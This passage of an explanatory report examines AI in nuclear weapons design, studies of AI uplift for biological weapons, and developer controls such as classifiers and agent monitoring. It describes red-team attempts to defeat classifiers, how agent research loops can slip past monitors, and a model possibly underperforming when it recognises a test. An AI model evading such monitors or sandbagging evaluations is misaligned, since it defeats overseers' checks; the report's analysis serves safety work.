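| October 2025 to the drop on 19 May | About 7.5 months | 3.2 times |
| Time that would give NNSA's figure | 3.4 months | 7 times |

Some press reports conflate the first two rows. Aerospace Testing International, for example, writes that engineers designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, although the drops came later. NNSA does not show how it calculated its figure, which might refer only to manufacturing. The savings were probably largest there, because the team printed the whole body in less than six days.

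The cost claims also differ. A Sandia executive gives the same figure of 15 for the reduction in the cost of producing the vehicles, while Williams expects "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in the cost of each flight test. He puts a conventional test vehicle at $1 million to $2 million. A fifteenfold reduction would bring that to about $67,000–$133,000, and a tenfold reduction to $100,000–$200,000. Both claims could be right, since a flight test has costs beyond the vehicle.

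Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the team changed the design and manufacturing methods together and did not print a conventionally designed vehicle. Turner credited much of the saving to printing. The five-month figure also excludes the time an industry team spent getting the AI model to work on Venado, which Williams says was most of a year. Later projects can use that work without repeating it.

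The project also began in October, several weeks before the order that created the Genesis Mission, so its success is better evidence of what the laboratories could do with their existing models and supercomputers than of what the new platform can do. Even a 4.8-fold gain is large for a government engineering project.

### The case for using AI in weapons design

Williams argues that the United States needs to respond faster when a rival develops an unexpected weapon. Warheads take years to develop, skilled designers are scarce and production is expensive. He takes Aires Tide as a sign that AI and 3D printing can ease all these limits. He wants to speed up planned warhead upgrades and to develop "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" outside the current programme, quickly enough to influence an adversary's decisions.

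He rejects the idea that this would restart an arms race. In his view, the United States is in a "capabilities race" in science and manufacturing, and rivals have less reason to create a new threat if a country can quickly build a weapon to match it.

On safety, Williams says that AI can help design weapons, but only the president can decide to launch them, and engineers keep the final say over designs. He adds that outsiders could not get a useful weapon design simply by asking an AI model, because the laboratories run their models on classified computers with no outside connection.

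Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, addressed a common fear about AI and nuclear weapons when he told Scientific American that nobody in the military or the government is proposing to let AI launch a nuclear attack. He sees AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing. Los Alamos has used the most advanced computers available since the 1940s, and staff there told Vox they regard AI as another tool.

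Even when a person makes the final choice, software can limit the options. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders in war may choose from an algorithm's list and overlook better options that it left out. An engineer who picks from a few designs after software has discarded thousands faces a similar problem, though with more time and the benefit of physical tests.

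### What critics say

The main dispute is over arms racing. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, argues in its *Letter to the Editor, Pleasanton Weekly* that AI could let the laboratory design and modernize nuclear weapons faster while avoiding public oversight. The group considers this especially dangerous now that New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also lists arms racing as one of three ways AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

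Williams's argument depends on how rivals react. If they conclude that the United States will quickly match anything they build, they may decide that a new weapon is not worth the cost. They could just as easily decide that they need the same fast design system. In terms of the arms-race table from the previous section, he claims that B does better by holding back once A goes ahead. He offers no historical case or other evidence for this.

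US officials have said since the 2000s that a country able to produce weapons quickly can keep fewer spare warheads in storage. Faster design could support reductions for the same reason, but Williams uses it to argue for additional types of weapon.

Those new types are controversial. Supporters of smaller or more precise nuclear weapons think that an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use them, and that this makes war less likely. Opponents worry that leaders will be more willing to use them. Kimball criticizes the United States, China and Russia for pursuing "more usable" weapons for regional wars. This disagreement is much older than AI, but cheaper and faster design makes it easier for governments that agree with the supporters to build such weapons.

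A technical objection is that nobody can be sure an untested warhead will work. The US has no explosive tests of a new design to compare with its simulations, and its data from before 1992 are less useful the more a design differs from the old ones. An AI search may also choose designs that work only because of errors in the simulator. Aires Tide is weak evidence against this objection, because the laboratories can build and fly as many copies of a test vehicle as they can afford, but they can't test a warhead by setting off a nuclear explosion.

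In the 2000s, US weapons laboratories proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead that they hoped to certify without an explosive test. In 2007, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, found that certification was not yet assured and that the plan for it needed more work. Congress then cut the project's funding. Simulation has improved greatly since then, and designers can also limit a search to small changes from tested weapons. But an AI search would be most useful for finding novel designs, which this limit restricts, and a government that wanted a very different warhead might feel more pressure to resume testing.

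Critics also appeal to Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits members, including the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. The nuclear powers reply that the treaty sets no deadline and does not forbid them to modernize their weapons. Using AI does not change that legal argument, but a programme to design new types of warhead within months would be harder to reconcile with the treaty's purpose than one that keeps old warheads safe.

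Tri-Valley CAREs raises a more local concern, that AI will make a secretive laboratory's decisions even harder for workers and regulators to understand. The Energy Department plans to record the reasons for design choices, which might help inspectors with security clearance but would do little for the public, who could not see the records.

### Other countries and conventional weapons

There is much less evidence about weapons laboratories outside the United States. Kimball writes that the Chinese and Russian militaries, like the American one, are adding AI to their conventional forces and to the systems that carry information and orders for nuclear forces, but this concerns military operations rather than weapons design. The Department of Energy justifies its plans by citing adversaries' "clear intent" to speed up weapons development, but gives no details of what those adversaries are doing.

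China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France have similar reasons to use research loops. All four stopped explosive nuclear testing between 1990 and 1996, and their weapons laboratories rely on supercomputer simulations. They plausibly use AI in similar ways, but a shared motive is weak evidence that they do. None of the sources above shows whether any of the four has an agent that proposes and tests weapon designs.

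American laboratories have reasons to advertise their successes because they need money from Congress and partners in industry. A more secretive government could have an equally capable system and announce nothing, so American publicity does not show that the United States is ahead.

The clearest evidence for conventional weapons is the US plan to apply the same agents to conventional and nuclear designs. The plan lists large metal castings and forgings as a particular bottleneck. Conventional weapons may benefit sooner than nuclear ones, because engineers can test complete prototypes and feed the measurements back into the loop. The methods behind Aires Tide could also carry over, since the shape and structure of a fast-moving vehicle matter regardless of its payload. But the plan contains no report of a finished weapon, and a military that uses AI to find targets may not have used it to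 design its missiles.

### Why controls on misuse don't reach the state

Many proposed safeguards rely on *managed access*, in which a supplier gives a model, tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A national weapons laboratory passes such a check easily because its staff have security clearances and can legally design nuclear weapons as part of their job. The Genesis order requires strict vetting of users, which keeps outsiders off the platform but does not limit what the government does with it.

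As another safeguard, a public chatbot can refuse dangerous requests, and its developer can look for suspicious patterns in how people use it. According to Williams, the model behind Aires Tide came with guardrails configured for national security work. It runs on computers with no outside connection, and only the US government receives its output. An AI company can't monitor what users ask in such a system.

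An AI company could use its contract to limit how the government uses its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* (2026) discusses this option after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of AI in classified settings. It points out that nobody has clearly defined "all lawful use", and that a company's limits matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards support them. A company can also refuse to supply a model, but the government may find another supplier or run a model that anyone can download, as the Argonne team did in its materials study.

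The limits that can bind a state's own programme are mostly political: budgets, domestic law, treaties and the willingness of scientists to take part. Treaties forbid their members to develop biological or chemical weapons, so a government's approval would not make such a programme legal. The nuclear powers accept no equivalent ban on nuclear weapons, and classification and export laws mainly keep nuclear secrets from others.

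Existing promises about AI and nuclear weapons do not cover weapon design. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A country could honour that agreement while using AI agents to design every new warhead. Kimball's proposals, such as automatic barriers against escalation in command systems, would not restrict design either.

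Extending such agreements to design would be difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) warns that countries would struggle to verify international restrictions on AI, and recommends that they also manage the risks through self-imposed limits. A treaty that limits deployed weapons or bans nuclear tests could still restrain a programme without anyone inspecting the AI that designed its warheads.

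## How much the loops could help non-state groups

A state weapons laboratory already has experts, test data and materials, while a terrorist group or a lone attacker usually lacks all three. A research loop might therefore help such people more than a state, or it might make no difference because something else still stops them.

Some groups already try to use AI for violence. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research finding that members of the militant group Boko Haram used several commercial AI tools for weapons engineering, combat operations and propaganda. Studies of how much AI helps have mostly looked at biology, and they have tested chatbots and single agents. None of the studies below gave beginners a complete loop with its own simulator or robotic laboratory.

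### What each method can show

Researchers can measure uplift as the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without it)

Some studies report a ratio instead, which can sound more dramatic. If AI raises someone's chance of success from 1 percent to 4 percent, the chance has quadrupled, but the gain is only three percentage points.

Only a controlled trial measures both probabilities. The other common methods give indirect evidence.

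| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test: a model answers difficult questions | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | Whether a beginner could use the answers |
| Agent task: an agent does a job with software | Whether it can do the computer work alone | Whether the result works in a laboratory |
| Novice trial: some beginners get AI and others don't | How much difference AI makes to the tasks tested | Newer models, longer projects and more determined people |
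| Expert red team: specialists try to get dangerous help | Whether a model gives such help, and whether it is accurate | How much a non-expert would gain from it |

Models have beaten experts on knowledge tests since early 2025. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties. The best-known test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The newest OpenAI model scored about 61 percent, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the test.

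A beginner still has to ask the right question and recognize a good answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this with tasks done on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. On the virology test, those with models scored 28 percent, better than the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because participants used older models, but some is probably because beginners ask poor questions or reject correct answers.

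### RAND's test of seven agents

Biological tools are specialized programs, often AI models, that predict or design biological molecules or systems. Most need an expert operator. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to reduce the need for expertise by choosing a suitable tool, explaining how to use it and translating a plain-English request into the input the tool needs.

In June 2026 the research organization RAND published a test of these abilities, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). It covered seven models, four closed and three with weights that anyone can download. The researchers had in mind a user with some background in the life sciences but no experience with biological tools.

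The first part had 61 questions about which tool to use. Each question came in two versions, one with a list of 53 tools to choose from and one without. The agents could search the web, and each model answered everything three times. About half the questions asked only what a tool does, and six of the seven models scored above 80 percent on the multiple-choice version of these. The other questions described a realistic project that carried some risk, and many scores fell to between 30 and 70 percent. Refusals explain part of the fall, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Some of the project questions may also simply have been harder.

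In the second part, the agents had to run two tools on small demonstration tasks, with ten attempts at each version of a task. Most of the agents that didn't refuse could do the work, but few did it every time. They usually had a sensible plan and then made one mistake. One model often gave up on the real tool because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions said it had everything it needed. Another missed gaps in a data file. A user who checked the work and asked follow-up questions could probably have caught many of these errors, so Lee and colleagues think the test may understate the risk.

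The researchers also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less expertise. Extra detail improved the results for one harmless protein, worsened them for another protein and had no consistent effect elsewhere. A user who knows more biology would not necessarily get better work from an agent.

The test did not measure uplift, because no people attempted the same tasks. A biologist might have learned to run either tool from its manual in a few days, in which case the agent would only have saved time. The researchers had also installed the tools beforehand, and they did not check whether any design would work in a laboratory. On the harmless task, the downloadable models did about as well as the closed ones. The task was too easy to reveal a gap in design skill, but the result suggests that basic tool use no longer requires a closed model.

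### ABC-Bench and the human experts

Unlike RAND's study, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) included a human comparison, testing eight models and hired experts on the same three biology tasks. The experts had a doctorate or similar industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Together they spent 175 hours on the work.

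| Task | Experts' average score | Models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA that join correctly | 33% | 70–100% |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 51–100% |
| A more sensitive design task | 22% | 39–78% (four models) |

Every model with a score beat the typical expert on that task, but the scores leave out refusals. Three models refused the sensitive task completely and a fourth refused it more than 90 percent of the time, so only four have scores for it. On the first task, three models refused more than half of the requests. The table therefore shows what the models can do when they do not refuse, and an ordinary user would often get less.

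The test's design may also help explain the experts' low scores. Each task was presented as a programming problem, whereas a biologist would normally use a design program with menus or work by hand. Several experts made coding errors that had nothing to do with biology. Between nine and 13 people attempted each task, for a fixed fee of $200 and with no feedback between tasks. Liu and colleagues accept that people might have done better under different conditions. The results are good evidence that agents can write laboratory software very well, but weaker evidence that they are better biologists than the experts.

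The team also tried the robot task on a real machine. An older OpenAI model wrote the instructions for joining pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, while a human assistant sent it photographs of the equipment. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model had been less reliable in simulation, probably because it didn't always use the simulator to check its work. On the real robot, the human assistant kept sending it error messages until the program ran. A research loop returns errors automatically, so tests that give an agent a single unchecked attempt may underestimate what a loop could do.

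### Beginners in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest physical trial so far. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

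*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that only 5.2 percent of the AI group (four people) and 6.6 percent of the internet group (five people) completed the core tasks. Results on smaller parts of the work looked more favourable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures, although the overall result was not statistically significant. Those 16 measures are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because they come from the same people and success at one step affects the next.

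The trial was large for a laboratory study but too small to rule out a useful effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If AI doubled the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to detect it reliably. Active Site had about 77. A rough 95 percent range for the true difference runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result excludes a very large benefit from the 2025 models but allows for a doubling.

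Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chats and found that many people in the AI group had failed at one task because they used the wrong pieces of DNA. Choosing the right ones required no laboratory skill, only a careful look at the sequences. Many readers had taken the group's failure as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the right pieces were among those they had asked for, but many had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

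This raises the success rate for the hands-on work from 21 percent (12 of 56) to 41 percent (12 of 29). The higher figure may overstate how well the average beginner would do, since people who chose correctly might also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the tasks that someone would have to complete. Even so, wrong advice clearly caused some of the failures that observers had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but they base this on tests of the advice, and nobody has yet shown it with people in a laboratory.

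Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give a more worrying picture. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for a sensitive virology task as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These results are compatible with Active Site's, because someone can write a workable procedure and still fail to carry it out. The British figure is better evidence of whether beginners can plan a long series of tasks, and Active Site's trial of whether they finish one.

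### What red teams and developers have found

Red teams look for the most harmful things a model will do. In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies described answers that had alarmed them. One of them, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

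Relman's experience let him judge the answers, but it also limits what his test can show, because a person without his training might not have understood the advice or noticed when it was wrong. The companies' reply also has a weakness, because a chatbot can save a beginner the work of finding and combining public information.

Developers combine such tests to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI uses two main levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to OpenAI wording quoted by ConductAtlas, a tracker of company policies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved "Critical" for a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. The second description comes close to a research loop with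 a robotic laboratory.

In 2025 the companies mostly acted out of caution. OpenAI treated some models as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that they met the definition. Anthropic said in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out significant uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. By November 2026 OpenAI had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol did meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report. OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking, but not for biology and chemistry.

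The commentary notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and that the models made a little progress on the Critical-level ones. Its author doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not certain, partly because a model that recognizes a test might perform below its ability. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, also found no step change in biology. But it found that a version without safeguards could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, with results between 78 and 107 percent of the reference score, depending on the tool. For a group that can't get a restricted tool, this ability may matter more than a slightly higher score on a knowledge test.

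OpenAI's newer tests are closer to what a loop does. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. In another, from an outside company, the model plans and runs a simulated laboratory project on harmless stand-in organisms. These tests are more like real research than a quiz is, but success in a simulated laboratory doesn't show that the same work would succeed in a real one.

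### Biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons

Almost all of this evidence is about biology. The obstacles for the other types of weapon are different, and AI helps less with some of them.

| Weapon type | Main obstacle for a small group | Evidence on AI uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Laboratory skill and access to the starting material | Many tests and a few controlled trials |
| Chemical | Obtaining ingredients and producing enough safely | Little beyond knowledge tests and the reversed drug search |
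| Nuclear | Fissile material | Almost none for non-state groups |

Biological agents can reproduce, so a group may need only a small amount and would not need a factory. Skill is therefore a large part of the barrier, and advice can improve skill. This is the main reason developers and governments worry most about biology.

A chemical weapon does not reproduce, so the harm it can do depends on how much a group can make and spread. Several experts who spoke to The Irish Times pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack showed that a private group can build such a weapon, but doing so took trained chemists, a great deal of money and the cult's own production plant. A better molecule from a design program would not have replaced any of these. Advice on production might have helped, but the published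 tests provide much less evidence about that than about biology.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a barrier that software can't remove. The International AI Safety Report has argued that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, limits what AI can contribute. Only states have built the industrial plants needed to produce it, so a non-state group would have to steal or buy it. Even a perfect weapon design would be useless without it. The loops at Los Alamos and Livermore are therefore much more relevant to states than to terrorists.

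### Why the lack of a known case is weak evidence

There is no publicly known case of an AI agent independently running a biological weapons project. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started such a project, bought the materials, made a dangerous organism without supervision or released one. It adds that this lack of evidence should not end the inquiry.

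Serious attempts were rare long before AI, so a few quiet years reveal very little. Suppose that, without AI, the public would learn of one serious attempt every ten years on average. If attempts occur independently, the chance of seeing none in a period is

P(none) = e^(−λ)

where λ is the average number expected in that period. Over two years λ is 0.2, which gives an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing. If AI had tripled the rate, λ would be 0.6 and the chance would still be 55 percent. Two years without a case is only about one and a half times as likely if AI has had no effect as it is if AI has tripled the danger. The numbers are invented, but any rare event gives a similar answer.

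The quiet period also mostly predates the most capable agents, and a weapons project can take years. A group that failed, or that is still working, would have good reason to stay hidden. Looking only for projects that an agent runs by itself would also miss the more likely danger, which is a person using AI for help. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several people who may have been trying to use its models to turn pathogens into weapons, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Some of the suspicious requests seemed to come from state laboratories abroad. Blocked requests are evidence of interest, though they can't show what the users would have achieved.

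### The premise that divides the experts

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the uplift is small. A biological weapon requires a long series of steps, most of them physical, and all of them have to work. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is below 1 percent. AI helps with research and planning, but the remaining steps need equipment and years of practice.

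Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that it is risky to rely on would-be attackers' inexperience to keep people safe.

Olvera's own example shows how much depends on which steps AI can improve:

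| Assumption | Chance of completing all seven steps |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step, one attempt each | 0.8% |
| AI raises three steps to 90% | 4.6% |
| AI raises all seven steps to 90% | 48% |
| 50% at every step, four independent attempts each | 64% |

The last row is the most important, because a determined group can keep trying after a failure. But the attempts are independent only if the person changes something each time. A beginner who keeps making the same mistake gains nothing from a fourth try. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a beginner with AI advice can find out what went wrong and correct it. If so, beginners can learn the practical skills in a few months, and AI could provide large uplift. If the diagnosis depends on sight, touch and long experience, most people will still fail at the physical steps.

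The evidence partly supports each side. In the 2025 trial, more than nine in ten beginners could not finish after eight weeks of AI advice, which fits Olvera's view. The reanalysis of that trial supports Jia and her colleagues, because many failures came from bad advice that newer models would probably not give. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still judged the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk to be relatively limited, according to enikos.gr. He was more concerned about future models built for biological research. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September that a major disruption or a real biological incident could come within a year.

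The trial is now a poor guide to current models, because they have improved most at the part of the work where its participants got the worst advice. Uplift today is probably greater than the trial measured, at least in biology, but how much greater depends on the physical steps, and the newer models have hardly been tested with beginners on those. Repeating the trial with a late-2026 model and more time for failed attempts would test the disputed premise directly.

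Even a good estimate of how much the loops would help non-state groups would leave the number of would-be attackers uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that many people with ordinary abilities would cause mass harm if it became easy. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Both can be right, because more than a billion people use AI, and even if only a tiny share of them intend mass harm, that could be a large number.

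## Controls on the model and the agent

Nobody knows how many people would try to cause mass harm with a research loop, so AI developers limit what users can get from the models that run one. They have six main controls:

| Control | What it inspects | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training documents | Before training | Less knowledge of related peaceful subjects |
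| Trained refusal | The user's request | As the model answers | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Before and during each answer | Extra computing and wrongly blocked work |
| Trusted access | The user's identity, employer and stated purpose | Before the user gets the model | Delay, and the exclusion of some scientists |
| Monitoring of tool calls | An agent's actions across a project | During and after the project | Stored data, less privacy and staff time |
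| Approval checkpoints | A proposed action | Before the action | Waiting for a person |

### Filtering the training data

Before training starts, a program can search the documents a model will learn from and remove the most dangerous ones. Deciding what to remove is hard because the same information can help someone develop a vaccine, as Anthropic points out in a misuse report described in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A strict filter would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

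In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted extensive retraining on the missing subject, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer, but they could still use such information if it was in the prompt. A research loop normally puts published papers into the prompt, so filtering protects less against a loop than against a chatbot that can't search. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that further training may partly restore what a filter removed.

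### Refusals and classifiers

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests by giving them examples and rewarding answers that decline. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but each developer has to decide which requests the model should refuse. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, wrote 512 prompts, mostly about controlled drugs, and tried them on four models. One model refused none of them, two refused 10 and 20 percent, and the strictest refused 73 percent. All four models are now obsolete, but the spread shows how much a scientist's experience can depend on which developer's model they use.

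A classifier is a separate program that can block an answer even if the model is willing to give it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic developed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cheap check runs on every exchange while the model is writing. It uses the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and converts them into a probability:

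p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is a list of activations, and w and b are values fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless. If p is high, a second stage combines p with the score of a language model trained to recognize harmful exchanges. Only the second stage can block the answer, so it is acceptable for the first stage, which takes little compute, to raise many false alarms. In an earlier two-stage design, about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage.

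On real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Its predecessor refused 0.38 percent and required 23 percent more computation. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a matching figure for the new system's added computation, but their comparisons suggest it is around 1 percent. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts found such methods for the earlier two-stage design, with substantial effort.

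Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can interrupt a research loop, which may exchange thousands of messages with the model. If each exchange has an independent chance f of being wrongly blocked, the chance of completing n exchanges without a wrongful block is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 1,000 exchanges, that is about 2 percent at the old rate and 61 percent at the new one. In practice, blocks cluster by subject, so a virology laboratory might trigger several a day while a fan study might never trigger one.

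### The base-rate problem

Suppose an AI company hosts a million research projects, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious projects and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 |
| Missed or correctly left alone | 0 or 1 | About 998,990 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged projects are malicious. In general,

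share of flagged projects that are malicious = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all projects that are malicious, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate projects that it wrongly flags. A perfect catch rate would hardly change the result, because it would add at most one true alarm. Cutting f to a tenth would remove about 900 false ones.

If the company bans every flagged user, it will punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. If a person instead reviews each case for half an hour, the whole list will take about 500 hours, which is manageable for a company with a million projects. But half an hour with the records may not be enough to tell whether a project is malicious.

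### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In 2025, Anthropic and NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, NNSA staff gave the company a list of warning signs that help distinguish weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

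Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if the test used 300. That is too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors on 80 of them. At that false-alarm rate, the million projects in the example above would produce more than 30,000 false alarms. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 harmless prompts and no errors.

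The classifier produced some false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. These were identified as harmless in a later step, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was in use. At the time of the announcement, it monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic, so some dangerous conversations could have gone unexamined.

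### Why a loop is harder to judge than a question

A research loop divides its work into many small requests, such as finding papers, building a mesh, submitting 20 runs and ranking the results. Most of these look the same in a peaceful project and a harmful one, so the purpose is harder to detect than when someone asks a chatbot how to make a weapon. The reversed drug search at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed little except the objective, so a monitor that checked everything else could have missed it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes the same difficulty in biology, where a single request can look legitimate even if it contributes to a dangerous project.

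In URSA's built-in safety check, a language model gives a yes or no answer on whether a system command is safe before the execution agent runs it. The prompt tells the model to assume that Python and Julia programs are safe because the files come from a trusted source, and it does not mention the goal of the research. The check might therefore stop a command that would delete the user's files, but it has no basis for stopping a simulation that serves a harmful purpose. Grosskopf and colleagues say that the check currently gives only minimal protection.

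The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because the warning signs may be spread across tool calls, code and the data an agent opens. For a research loop, a monitor could record the objective, the design space and the tools, and compare them with the project's stated purpose. It could then flag for closer review a project to design a fan that starts using a toxicity model, or a drug project whose objective switches from penalizing toxicity to rewarding it.

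A simple formula shows why whole sequences can be informative:

odds after n observations = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times more common an observation is in malicious projects than in legitimate ones. If 10 in a million projects are malicious, the starting odds of malice are about 1 to 100,000. A slightly suspicious step with an L of 1.2 barely changes them. Fifty such steps, if independent, multiply the odds by about 9,000 and raise the probability of malice to roughly 8 percent, which is high enough to justify a human review. But steps that are equally common in both kinds of project have an L of 1, so even thousands of them don't change the odds. In that case, a clear view of the project's objective may be more informative than the rest of the log. Real steps also aren't independent, so fifty warnings may provide no more evidence than one.

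Monitoring of this kind requires stored records. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days for its model Fable 5, a policy that the company says hurts it with customers. A laboratory with unpublished designs or patient data may object to having them stored. Thirty days may also be too short to monitor a project like GPT-5's protein experiments at Ginkgo, which lasted six months.

An AI company sees only the text that passes through its model. If the simulator runs on the customer's own supercomputer and returns a column of scores, the company may not be able to tell what the scores measure.

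### Checking the user and the project

Trusted access is a form of managed access based on who the user is. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and made Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Under such an arrangement, a vaccine laboratory whose requests are repeatedly refused could apply for the less restricted version. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving defensive projects such access first.

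Vetting users adds paperwork and delay, and a well-known university will usually find it easier to prove its credentials than a small company or an independent scientist. Credentials are also imperfect evidence of intent. In the five biology cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, the users it blocked were working scientists, whom a vetting system is likely to approve. CBS News reports that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm".

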